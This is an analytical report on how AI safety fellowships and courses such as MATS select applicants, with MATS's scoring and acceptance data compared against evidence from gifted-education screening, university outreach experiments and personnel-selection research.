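# Designing admissions for AI safety research training: evidence from academic selection

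## How AI safety training programmes choose their researchers

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It covers technical work on making AI systems reliable and controllable, and policy work on the laws and institutions that govern them. Many researchers enter the field through short courses and fellowships, which nonprofits and AI companies run outside the university degree system. These programmes turn most applicants away. The MATS fellowship, which runs in Berkeley and London, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers, according to MATS (2026).

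Admissions staff use a CV, some short answers and perhaps a test to predict who will do good research several months later. They rarely find out what happened to the people they rejected. Schools, science competitions and grant agencies have made similar decisions for much longer, and economists and psychologists have studied the results with better methods. But much of that evidence concerns children and students, so it may not apply to adults who want to change career.

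### From first course to full-time fellowship

The usual starting point is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, offers several, including one on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) and one on governing the most advanced models. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of routes into the field, lists application deadlines in November 2026 for both. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, reports that BlueDot has trained over 7,000 people since 2022, though this figure is best treated as rough.

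Bootcamps such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teach practical skills. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) ARENA brings engineers to London for four to five weeks and pays for their travel, visas, accommodation and meals. Its ninth round ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026. It requires Python programming and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. The full curriculum is public, so rejected applicants can work through it alone.

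SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is a part-time programme whose participants work remotely on a mentor's project alongside a job or a degree. Larkin cites a May 2026 forum guide's estimate that part-time remote programmes accept closer to 20% of applicants, compared with roughly 3–10% at the selective full-time ones.

The full-time fellowships pay people to do research under a mentor. Three of the best known are MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program (run by the AI company Anthropic) and Astra (run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley).

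| Fellowship | Length | Pay per week | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,600 | $19,200 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 | about $65,000 |
| Astra | 5 months | about $1,900 | $42,000 |

The MATS stipend is for the cohort starting in January 2027 and comes with free housing, food and $24,000 of computing power. Anthropic's weekly rate is for the rounds starting in May and July 2026, and the total comes from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic's fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Astra is for people moving into full-time AI safety work or founding organisations, and does not require experience in the field. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) lists a further five-month round for 2027.

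Estimates of these fellowships' acceptance rates vary by source. Pivotal, which runs a smaller research fellowship, estimates that programmes like its own accept 1–5% of applicants and that it accepts around 3%. The forum guide that Larkin cites gives a rate of about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program, based on more than 2,000 applications. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring in the field, reports rates below 3% for many research fellowships, but this rests on Żurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time. MATS's counts are the most reliable of these figures and give a rate of about 5.5%. MATS, the largest programme, may therefore be easier to enter than many smaller ones.

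Applications have grown, though it is hard to say by how much. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly 20-fold over three years. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows a much smaller, uneven rise over the last five cohorts: 1,184 completed applications for cohort 6.0, then 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 for cohort 10.0. Either most of the growth came before cohort 6.0 or the two sources count different things.

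### The summer 2026 round at MATS

MATS groups its fellows into streams, each with a shared research agenda and one mentor or team of mentors. Streams used to review their own applicants. MATS moved part of this review to a central process for cohort 9.0, and cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, was the first with a full central review.

Applicants began by submitting their background and choosing among five tracks: empirical research, theory, technical governance, policy and strategy, and computing infrastructure. They also took a screening test graded by a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The model filtered out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and suggested streams that might suit the others.

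In the next stage a language model scored the remaining applicants' materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, MATS combined the scores into a composite:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20), so mathematics made up only 7% of the composite. MATS also multiplied the research score by how relevant the applicant's experience was to the streams they wanted. Applicants with direct experience kept their full research score, those with adjacent experience kept 85% of it, and those with distant experience kept 60%.

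This multiplier has a large effect. Suppose each score is out of ten, and an applicant gets 8 for research, 6.9 for technical execution and 6 for soft skills. With directly relevant experience, the composite is about 7.3. If the same research record comes from a distant field, the composite falls to about 5.7, and even a perfect technical score would restore only 1.1 of the 1.6 points lost. Yet MATS (2026), in its call for the following round, said it was looking for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers with no machine-learning experience. Discounting distant experience is reasonable if research skill transfers poorly between fields, but if it transfers well, the discount underrates the people MATS was trying to attract.

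About 600 applicants reached the final stage, where they applied to particular streams. Each stream reviewed and ranked its own applicants. About 120 people received offers and about 63 more joined a waiting list. One mentor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, chose fellows through a parallel process with a trial phase.

Streams saw roughly a quarter of the original pool, so about three-quarters of the applicants who missed out did so before any mentor had reviewed their application, largely because of scores from a language model. Most programmes seem uncomfortable relying on AI this much. Żurek notes, on anecdotal evidence, that staff at AI safety programmes are usually sceptical of having AI review CVs, except sometimes to weed out the most obvious mismatches.

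The streams also disagreed about what makes a good candidate. MATS found that streams in interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI models, gave most weight to mathematics and research skills. Streams in control and oversight, which look for ways to supervise AI systems that may not be trustworthy, favoured software engineering and soft skills. In streams that test what models are capable of, candidates with higher soft-skills scores were slightly less likely to be selected, other things being equal. The composite is a compromise between these preferences. MATS has found that what is in an application is only loosely related to how mentors later rate the fellow.

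Later in the year, MATS added a 10-week autumn cohort, from 28 September to 4 December, as part of a move from two cohorts a year to three. It also opened tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building (starting organisations and bringing people into the field). The round for January 2027 had seven tracks, including systems security.

For that round, MATS asked applicants for two long answers of about 200 to 600 words, the names of two referees, and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical-track applicants who advanced then took one or two standard assessments of research taste (judgement about which questions are worth pursuing) and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. They had to pass this stage before choosing streams, while applicants in the other tracks chose streams straight away. Final offers depended on a matching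 process that used mentors' rankings of applicants and applicants' rankings of streams. In its account of the summer round, MATS mentions only rankings by the streams.

According to Built In, selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program starts with an application and reference check, continues with technical assessments and interviews, and ends with a research discussion. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to do research than about credentials, and does not require a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers.

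### What the field is short of

What the field lacks partly determines whether a programme should worry more about admitting the wrong people or rejecting the right ones. Trainees are not obviously in short supply, since Żurek reports that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected to finish research programmes in 2026. That total presumably includes large part-time programmes as well, because MATS's summer cohort had only 120 fellows and Anthropic has had just over 200 since early 2025.

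The clearest shortage is of experienced people who can supervise others. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations with money to hire still hold back. These organisations pick people who need little supervision, and they rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Fellowships are useful to them because a mentor watches a fellow work for months. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

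Żurek reaches much the same conclusion and adds that research managers are particularly hard to find. Żurek draws heavily on posts by MATS, including Teichman's, so the two accounts are not independent. However, recent programmes also support the conclusion. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) opened a residency for professors, technical founders and very senior engineers, at a rate equivalent to $350,000–500,000 a year. It reasoned that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more as AI models improve. MATS has also started a residency, for up to 30 researchers a year with their own agendas.

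AI safety also seems to be short of operations staff and grantmakers. Żurek reports that senior operations staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, are among the hardest people to recruit, and that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in the field. Research fellowships do little to fill these roles because they select for research skill, and so tend to exclude people who would be good at them. Żurek also suspects a shortage of founders and leaders but found no systematic data to confirm it.

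Readers of the review challenged its claim that almost no pool of experienced field-builders exists outside the AI safety community. Żurek replied to the first that such people exist but recruiters have no obvious place to find them. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that the environmental, labour and social justice movements have decades of experience in field-building, and that the people who do this work belong to networks, many of them on sites such as LinkedIn. If that reader is right, the shortage is partly due to where organisations look.

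People in the field disagree about whether it still needs more junior researchers. MATS describes reducing the risks of powerful AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, and is expanding accordingly. Some hiring data support this view. Anthropic has hired over 35% of its past fellows full-time, and MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, although without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. Teichman's interviewees also strongly preferred, at present, what MATS calls "iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that good candidates are not plentiful.

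The opposing view is that supervisors are scarce, and if organisations cannot absorb the juniors they already see, training more will mostly leave more people waiting for jobs. AI may also be reducing the work available to juniors. The organisations Teichman spoke to expected demand for junior technical roles to fall within two to five years, because senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools and are better at spotting bad output. Those interviews took place in late 2025, and AI agents have improved quickly since then, so the fall may come sooner. However, nobody had checked the accuracy of the forecasts in MATS's previous report, from 2024.

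Both views can be partly right, because "junior researcher" means something different in each. Many capable people want to enter the field, but far fewer can work with little supervision soon after they arrive, and employers say they cannot find people who can. An admissions process that could identify them would be valuable even if the total number of fellows stopped growing.

### Counting the mistakes

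Four terms help describe how well an admissions process works. A *false positive* is an admitted applicant who does not do well. A *false negative* is a rejected applicant who would have done well. The *selection ratio* is the share of applicants who are admitted. *Validity* is the correlation between an assessment score and later performance. A validity of 0 means the score does not predict performance at all, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

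Imagine a fellowship with 1,000 applicants and 50 places, so that the selection ratio is 5%. Suppose that 100 of the applicants would do well if admitted, and that the assessment has a validity of 0.5. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the results look roughly like this:

| | Would do well | Would not do well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 19 | 31 (false positives) | 50 |
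| Rejected | 81 (false negatives) | 869 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The assessment finds about 19 good fellows, whereas a lottery would find about 5. Even so, most of the people admitted do not do well, and the programme rejects four-fifths of the applicants who would have done well. At a validity of 0.3, the assessment would find about 12 good fellows.

Better testing could prevent only some rejections of good applicants. With 100 good applicants and 50 places, a perfect assessment would still turn away 50 people who would have done well. The other 31 false negatives come from errors of judgement, which gave their places to 31 false positives. When a programme hears that it has rejected someone excellent, it can usefully ask whether the cause was a shortage of places, which calls for more mentors, or a poor assessment, which calls for a better one.

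This simplified example treats "doing well" as yes-or-no, although one exceptional researcher may be worth more than several competent ones. The figure of 100 good applicants is also invented, and real programmes do not know how many good applicants they have.

### How schools and competitions differ

Much of the best evidence on selection comes from education. School tracking means sorting students by attainment into separate schools, classes or courses. French preparatory classes are intensive courses, normally two years long, that students take straight after secondary school to prepare for the competitive entrance exams of the *grandes écoles*, a group of highly selective colleges. Science olympiads are problem-solving contests for secondary-school students. Each country uses national rounds to choose a small team for an international final.

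The people in these systems are much younger than most fellowship applicants. Some German states sort children into school tracks at about ten, olympiad contestants are teenagers, and preparatory students are mostly 18 to 20. By contrast, MATS reports that 64% of applicants to its cohort 9.0 were at master's or doctoral level. An admissions team assessing adults has a longer record to judge and less future development to predict.

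The length and stakes also differ. A track can shape a child's schooling for years, and the exams at the end of a preparatory class largely decide which college a student attends. An olympiad final lasts a few days, and a contestant who does badly can still study science at university. A fellowship lasts between 10 weeks and five months, and though some fellows leave a job to take one, a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere or try again. MATS encourages people to reapply, does not count earlier attempts against them, and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times.

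## Reaching capable people who would not apply or be nominated

The table of false positives and false negatives above covers only people who applied. Someone who would have done well but never heard of the fellowship, or assumed it was for other people, does not appear in the programme's records. The programme loses a capable researcher whether it rejects them or they never apply, so it makes sense to count these people as false negatives too. Some of the best evidence on how many there are comes from a school district that stopped relying on nominations and tested everyone.

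### Testing every child in a Florida district

Many American schools run "gifted" programmes for children with high ability. In Florida, a child normally needs an IQ of at least 130 to qualify, where the average is 100. The threshold is 116 for children who are still learning English or whose families are poor enough to get free or cheaper school meals. Until 2005, one large district considered children only if a parent or teacher referred them. Black and Hispanic children made up 60% of the district's pupils but only 28% of its gifted third-graders (aged eight or nine).

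In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test, which teachers ran in class in under an hour. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 for the disadvantaged groups, could be referred to a psychologist for the full IQ test. Parents and teachers could still refer children, and the IQ thresholds stayed the same. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) compared about 40,000 third-graders from the two years before the change with about 38,000 from the two years after.

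| Group | Gifted, 2004–05 | Gifted, 2006–07 | Change in odds, allowing for the existing trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 3.3% | 5.5% | +45% |
| Disadvantaged (116 threshold) | 1.4% | 4.3% | +174% |
| Other pupils (130 threshold) | 5.1% | 6.6% | +11% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +118% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +74% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | +12% |

The changes in odds for White pupils and for pupils under the higher threshold are too small to distinguish from zero. About four-fifths of the children the screening added were from the disadvantaged group. Of the added children, 29% had English-speaking parents, compared with 74% of those the old system would have found.

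Among disadvantaged pupils, the newly found children had the same average IQ, about 124, as those whom adults would have referred anyway. A fifth of the newly found children scored 130 or more, enough to qualify under the higher threshold. But as a group they scored about a third of a standard deviation lower in the state's reading and maths tests than the children adults would have referred. Parents and teachers seem to have missed children who were just as able but did less well at school.

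Under financial pressure, the district cut its budget for IQ testing in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the gifted share had fallen back to its 2004–05 level. If the screening had worked by making parents and teachers more alert, some of the gain should have lasted. Its disappearance suggests that a programme has to repeat this kind of outreach in every round.

The district had to do a moderate amount of extra testing. The share of third-graders with an IQ test on record rose from 16% to 24%, which meant between three and four extra IQ tests for each additional child identified as gifted, on top of the classroom test. This was only one district, though, and Card and Giuliano note that the non-verbal test and the lower threshold may both have been important to the result.

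### Why a nomination stage loses so many people

In *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, McBee, Peters and Miller (2016) calculated how much nominations generally impair the identification of gifted children. When a child needs a nomination before taking a test, the test can screen out a weak candidate whom a teacher wrongly nominated, but it can't identify a strong candidate whom nobody nominated. Adding a nomination stage therefore always lowers *sensitivity*, the share of qualified people whom the process finds.

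Their analysis is a mathematical model and does not follow real pupils. It treats each teacher as giving every pupil a private score and nominating everyone above some level. Every score, from teacher or test, is a true value plus random error, and all of these follow bell curves. A pupil counts as qualified if their true score on the final test is in the top 10%. Sensitivity then depends mainly on how high teachers set the bar for nomination and how closely their scores correlate with the test. (The study calls this correlation the "validity" of the nomination, but it measures agreement with the test and says nothing about later performance.)

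If every pupil takes a very reliable test, it identifies 84 of every 100 qualified pupils. It misses the other 16 because they have a bad day or bad luck with the questions. The table shows how many are identified when pupils must be nominated before taking the test. The three correlations are between one published teacher rating scale and three ability tests.

| Whom teachers nominate | Correlation 0.48 | Correlation 0.67 | Correlation 0.73 |
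|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 71 | 80 | 82 |
| Top 30% | 56 | 69 | 74 |
| Top 20% | 44 | 59 | 64 |
| Top 10% | 28 | 40 | 45 |

In the model, the worst of the four choices for a school looking for the top 10% is the natural one, asking teachers to name pupils who seem to be in the top 10%. It misses more than half of the qualified pupils even at the highest correlation. Asking for everyone above average misses far fewer. At the lowest correlation, the strict bar reduces mistaken admissions only from about 16% of those admitted to 10%, a small benefit compared with losing two-thirds of the pupils the test would have identified. McBee and colleagues suspect that informal nominations do worse than published rating scales, though nobody knows by how much.

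They suggest telling teachers what the test measures, asking them to nominate many more pupils, or dropping nominations and giving everyone a cheaper test. They think a simple test for everyone will almost always find more qualified pupils than a poor nomination process followed by an elaborate test.

### Unequal chances to stand out

Open competitions let students show ability without a teacher's recommendation, but only where someone offers the competition. About 100,000 American students took the AMC 12, a 25-question maths paper, in 2007. *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?* (Ellison and Swanson, 2015) reports that only about 10% of US high schools offered it, and that probably only about half of the country's high-achieving students could take it at their own school.

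Results also varied widely among the schools that did take part. Ellison and Swanson counted students at ordinary public schools who scored at least 100, which is roughly as hard as a perfect score on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. After they adjusted for differences such as local education levels and ethnic make-up, about 32% of schools still produced high scorers at less than half the average rate. At the other end, 11% produced more than twice as many as their demographics would predict, and 1% produced more than five times the average.

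Any differences in how hard schools push their best students to enter do not seem to explain most of the gap, and neither does any clustering of gifted children's parents in certain places. The differences were larger still among students scoring at least 120, a level at which Ellison and Swanson argue that the choice to enter matters little. High scorers also tended to come from the same schools in 2003 and 2007, and several of the most surprising schools had a long-serving star teacher. Ellison and Swanson conclude that the high achievers we see are a small subset of those who could have reached that level in a different school. This remains an inference because students were not randomly assigned to schools. If it is right, many of the missing students never developed the skill because they needed better teaching years earlier, and no invitation or test at 17 would find them.

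Other people prove their ability early and still do less research than their peers. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, using their scores to compare people who were equally good as teenagers. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers and receive 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the contestants as a group could have produced about 10% more papers.

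These figures count only mathematics, so a contestant who chose to become an engineer adds to the gap. Even so, two people with equal ability at 18 may have very different publication records at 28, partly because one was born in a poorer country. A programme that scores research experience on CVs will rank that person lower.

Free teaching materials only partly solve this. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) randomly assigned 620 students in 44 countries to an online combinatorics course or to self-study. The course raised exam results by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and by an estimated 0.66 for students who engaged fully. But engagement varied widely, and the researchers could explain only about 9% of the variation. A bootcamp that publishes its curriculum, as ARENA does, should likewise expect that a few outsiders will work through it and gain a lot,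 and that it will be hard to guess in advance who they are.

### What an invitation changes

The University of Michigan has tested whether it can persuade qualified people to apply. It is the most selective college in its state, and many able students from poor families never apply, although it would often be their cheapest four-year option. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) used state records to find 3,910 low-income students with good grades and test scores. About half of them were missing from the admissions office's list of prospects, compiled from college fairs, its website and purchased lists of high scorers.

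The researchers chose about half of the students' schools at random. Students there received a large, bright packet with a letter in which the university's president praised their work and encouraged them to apply. The packet also promised four years of free tuition if they got in, with no financial forms to fill in. The promise cost the university little, because almost all students this poor got free tuition anyway. The promise gave students no advantage in admissions, and the admissions officers did not know who had received it.

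Of the students who got the packet, 68% applied, compared with 26% in the other schools. The share admitted rose from 15% to 32%, and the share who enrolled from 12% to 27%. The extra applicants were slightly weaker than those who would have applied anyway, but still stronger than the university's usual applicants. These figures imply about 2.5 extra applications for each extra student admitted, compared with about 3.5 applications per admitted student for the university as a whole.

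A follow-up experiment suggests that the original packet worked mainly because students knew before applying that they would not have to pay, and that the personal letter explained only a small part of the effect. Burland, Dynarski and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Certainty*, divided the schools of 1,796 students into three groups. One group of students got the original packet, which guaranteed free tuition. Another got a near-identical packet, with the same praise and signature, about an existing free-tuition scheme that required proof of need after applying. The rest got the usual brochures. The application rates were 63%, 43% and 35%, respectively. Enrolment was 17% with the brochures and 26% with the guarantee, and the second packet did not detectably change it.

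The recruits also did well once they arrived. Burland, Delaney and colleagues (2026) found in *Degrees of Mobility* that the original offer raised the share of students who earned a degree from a highly selective college by 12 percentage points. It did not raise the share with any degree after six years, because most of the students whose choice of college changed would otherwise have gone to a less selective four-year college.

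Michigan tests every eleventh-grader at school. This was in effect universal screening, and it gave the researchers a nearly complete list of qualified people to write to, which AI safety programmes lack.

### References, location and knowledge of the field

MATS accepts applications from anyone, so it has no formal nomination stage, but several informal ones remain. An applicant has to know that the field exists, be able to spend three months where the mentor wants them, and find people to vouch for them.

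There is more data on references than on any other admissions hurdle. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection more strongly than any other type of reference. It was only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellow, and accounting for the rest of the application removed most of that relationship. The analysis still recommends pointing out such references to the streams' reviewers, because they are a strong signal and take little effort to highlight.

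These references could reflect merit, since a referee who works in the field has probably seen the applicant do similar work and knows what good work looks like. They could also reflect access, since the easiest way to get such a referee is to have been on an earlier programme or to live near one of the field's few hubs. The weak link with mentors' ratings suggests that reviewers may be crediting an applicant's experience twice, once directly and once through the reference that came with it.

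However, mentors only rate people who got in. An applicant without a well-known referee probably needed a better record to get in, so fellows with and without such a referee could look equally good even if the reference was informative. This is selected-sample bias, which arises when we observe only people who were chosen on the traits we want to compare. MATS also cautions that its analysis of references and ratings had a small sample.

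The data therefore cannot show how much of the signal is merit, but they do give a reason to doubt the recommendation to highlight these references. Streams already favour applicants with known referees, and that does not justify drawing more attention to the references. The content of a reference may well be useful, and reviewers could read it without seeing where the referee works. MATS could test this by hiding referees' employers from a random half of its reviewers and comparing the rankings. The question matters beyond MATS because employers in the field also rely on endorsements from colleagues they trust, and a newcomer may be unable to get a reference without first getting a fellowship, which may itself depend on having one.

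Location can also exclude capable people. For summer 2026, MATS let mentors decide whether their fellows worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely. The programme was open to all nationalities, paid for travel, and reported that roughly half of fellows are international. Nationality is therefore not an absolute barrier, but most of these international fellows could be from other rich countries or already studying in the US or Britain. Whether someone can get a visa presumably has almost nothing to do with research ability, so visa requirements are a particularly wasteful filter. If they stop half of all potential applicants, they stop about half of the good ones.

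Knowledge of the field is harder to judge. MATS scores applicants on their theory of change, their account of how their work would reduce the risks from AI, and describes this in its analysis as an effective screen that takes few resources. A person who has followed the debates for two years will write a better answer than an equally able physicist who discovered them last month. Some of that difference reflects motivation, which a programme may reasonably select for, but the rest comes from exposure that a good introductory course could supply in a few weeks.

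### Cheap remedies and what they cost

A programme can ask only finalists for references, after they have done a test or work sample, so that nobody decides against applying because they lack a referee. It can also ask every referee the same specific questions, which makes it easier to compare a reference from a professor in Nairobi with one from a research lead in Berkeley.

Programmes can also ask for nominations from outside the field, provided they ask for enough names. If staff asked 50 professors of physics, statistics or computer science for six strong research students each, rather than the single best one, they would have 300 people to invite. In Michigan, the weakest letter raised the application rate by 8 percentage points and the strongest by 42. If the same range held here, the invitations would bring in 24 to 126 extra applications, an increase of 1% to 6% for a programme with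 2,200 applicants.

MATS makes about one offer for every 18 applications, so 126 average applicants would include about seven good enough for an offer. If the recruits were stronger than the usual pool by as much as Michigan's were, nine or ten would be good enough. Reading all 126 applications at 20 minutes each would take about 42 hours, though MATS would need less time because a language model does its early scoring.

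But these figures overstate what a fellowship with a fixed number of places would gain. In Florida, the number of gifted pupils grew as more children qualified. At a full fellowship, each recruit displaces another candidate, so the gain is only how much better the recruit is than the person displaced. Recruiting therefore helps most where good candidates are scarce, as with research managers and senior researchers, or where a programme has places it cannot fill.

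The applicants bear a burden too. Well over 100 of those 126 people would be rejected, some after a coding test of several hours. Michigan's admissions staff likewise did not want to give students false hopes. A short first step would help, such as a 20-minute test with no essays or referees. Programmes could offer it to everyone who finishes an introductory course, or to all new doctoral students in a university department. This is probably as close as AI safety can get to universal screening, and it is worth doing only if the test helps predict research performance.

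An invitation should also remove some uncertainty, since encouragement and information alone did little in Michigan. Fellowships already publish what they pay, so an outsider is more likely to wonder whether their background counts, whether anyone will read the application properly, and what happens if a visa does not come through. A programme could promise invited people that a researcher will review their work sample, and that they can take part remotely or defer if they cannot get a visa. Nobody seems to have tested such promises on adults with careers, and the Michigan results concern school-leavers and tuition fees. A programme could easily test them by making the promises to a random half of the people on the list and comparing how many in each half apply.

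## Choosing assessments that predict research performance

Giving more people a test helps only if the scores predict who will do good research. Psychologists have run hundreds of hiring studies comparing candidates' scores with their later performance, so there is good evidence on which assessments predict performance in ordinary jobs. There is much less evidence on research fellowships, and it covers only people who were admitted, which makes it easy to misread.

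### What predicts performance in ordinary jobs

The standard reference on hiring methods used to be a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which listed each method's validity as a predictor of overall job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) concluded that many of those figures were 0.10 to 0.20 too high. The table compares the 1998 estimates with the updated ones in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett and colleagues, 2023). Validity varies between workplaces, so the last column gives the value that the true validity exceeds in about nine workplaces out of ten.

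| Assessment | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Pessimistic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Scored life history | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

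In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is a task from the job, such as debugging a program. A scored life history is a questionnaire about past experience, in which the employer weights each answer by how well it predicted earlier employees' performance.

Assessments that resemble the job generally predict performance better than tests of general traits. How an organisation runs them also matters a lot. An interview with fixed questions and scoring has about twice the validity of an informal one, but even the validity of structured interviews ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across settings. Years of experience are easy to read off a CV but barely predict performance.

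Ability tests once ranked at the top, but they have fallen the furthest. The studies behind the 1998 figure were all at least 50 years old, and most of them concerned manufacturing jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) estimates their validity at only 0.22 in data from this century. An employer who uses several other methods loses little by leaving the ability test out. Sackett and colleagues estimate that a combination of six methods has a validity of 0.61 with the ability test and 0.56 without it.

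Some of this should carry over to fellowships, but research differs from most of the jobs in these studies, and a method that predicts steady competence may not predict original work. Job-knowledge tests and work samples also suit people who already have the relevant skills. A physicist new to AI safety would do badly on a test of the field's literature but could fix that with a month of reading. Ability tests may be more useful for fellowships than the table suggests, because they have long been strong predictors of how well people learn, and fellows have a lot to learn in 12 weeks. However, when Sackett and colleagues wrote, nobody had rechecked the studies of learning for the error that inflated the older job-performance figures. MATS's 20-minute reasoning test for January 2027 resembles an ability test, so it is reasonable as an early screen but a poor basis for ranking finalists.

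### Why the estimates fell

Part of the fall comes from newer data, and the rest from how earlier reviewers corrected for range restriction. Range restriction also affects any fellowship's data on its own fellows.

When an employer hires only people with high test scores, those people's scores lie close together. The small differences that remain predict little about who will perform better, so the correlation between score and performance is weaker among staff than it would be among all applicants. Let *r* be the correlation among applicants. Let *u* be the spread of scores among the people admitted, measured by the standard deviation, divided by the spread among all applicants. The correlation among the people admitted is then

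r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose a test has a validity of 0.40 and a programme admits the top tenth of applicants on that test alone. If scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.41, and the correlation among those admitted is about 0.18. A programme that checked the test on its own fellows would greatly underestimate its validity.

Researchers can invert the formula to estimate validity among applicants, but this requires *u*, which most hiring studies do not report. Reviewers therefore averaged *u* across the few studies that had followed applicants through selection, where restriction was often severe, and applied that average to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, who had been hired mostly on other grounds, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would have. In one European review of ability tests, corrections for range restriction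 and for errors in the performance ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested existing employees.

This criticism has held up fairly well. Oh and colleagues objected that range restriction can also matter among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they support a correction wherever the necessary data exist. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) also found that reviewers had overcorrected the figures for ability tests because they used national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants.

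A fellowship that ignores range restriction will underestimate how well its test predicts performance, and one that assumes too much range restriction will overestimate it. To correct for it accurately, a programme needs to work out how strongly it actually selected on the test.

### Coding scores and mentors' ratings at MATS

A May 2026 analysis of MATS's records is one of the few attempts in AI safety to compare applications with later performance. It has no named author, but people working at or with MATS probably wrote it, since it uses internal data and includes advice on designing the next round. Its best-known result concerns CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that applicants in several cohorts took.

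The analysis measures how well the test predicted admission with a statistic called the AUC, or area under the curve. Pick one admitted applicant and one rejected applicant at random. The AUC is the probability that the admitted one has the higher score. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every admitted applicant outscored every rejected one. The table combines these values with the correlation between coding scores and mentors' later ratings, from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

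| Cohort | Applicants tested | Passed the mentors' bar | AUC for passing | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

MATS calls this a paradox because the test predicts who gets in but not who does well. The link to admission is less surprising given that reviewers in these cohorts could see the coding scores. The AUC therefore partly measures how much reviewers relied on the scores, and it doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

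The correlations with ratings are more informative, but the samples are small. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.05. This is good evidence against a strong positive relationship among fellows, though a very weak one is still possible.

Other parts of the application may have predicted mentors' ratings better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a model that combined coding scores with education, technical background and, from cohort 8.0 on, central reviewers' scores explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. (The accompanying text says "less than 25%", but two of the three figures are higher.) These models covered only 57, 67 and 55 fellows, and in samples this small, even random predictors appear to explain some of the variation. The models seem to have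 used five predictors for cohort 7.0 and nine for each later cohort. The same numbers of random predictors would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% on average.

After a standard adjustment for this, the application explains roughly none of the variation in cohort 7.0, just under a quarter in 8.0 and about an eighth in 9.0. The last two figures correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34, which would be respectable in ordinary hiring if they held up in new cohorts. MATS correctly concludes that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy", but the central reviewers may have added something useful. Publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts.

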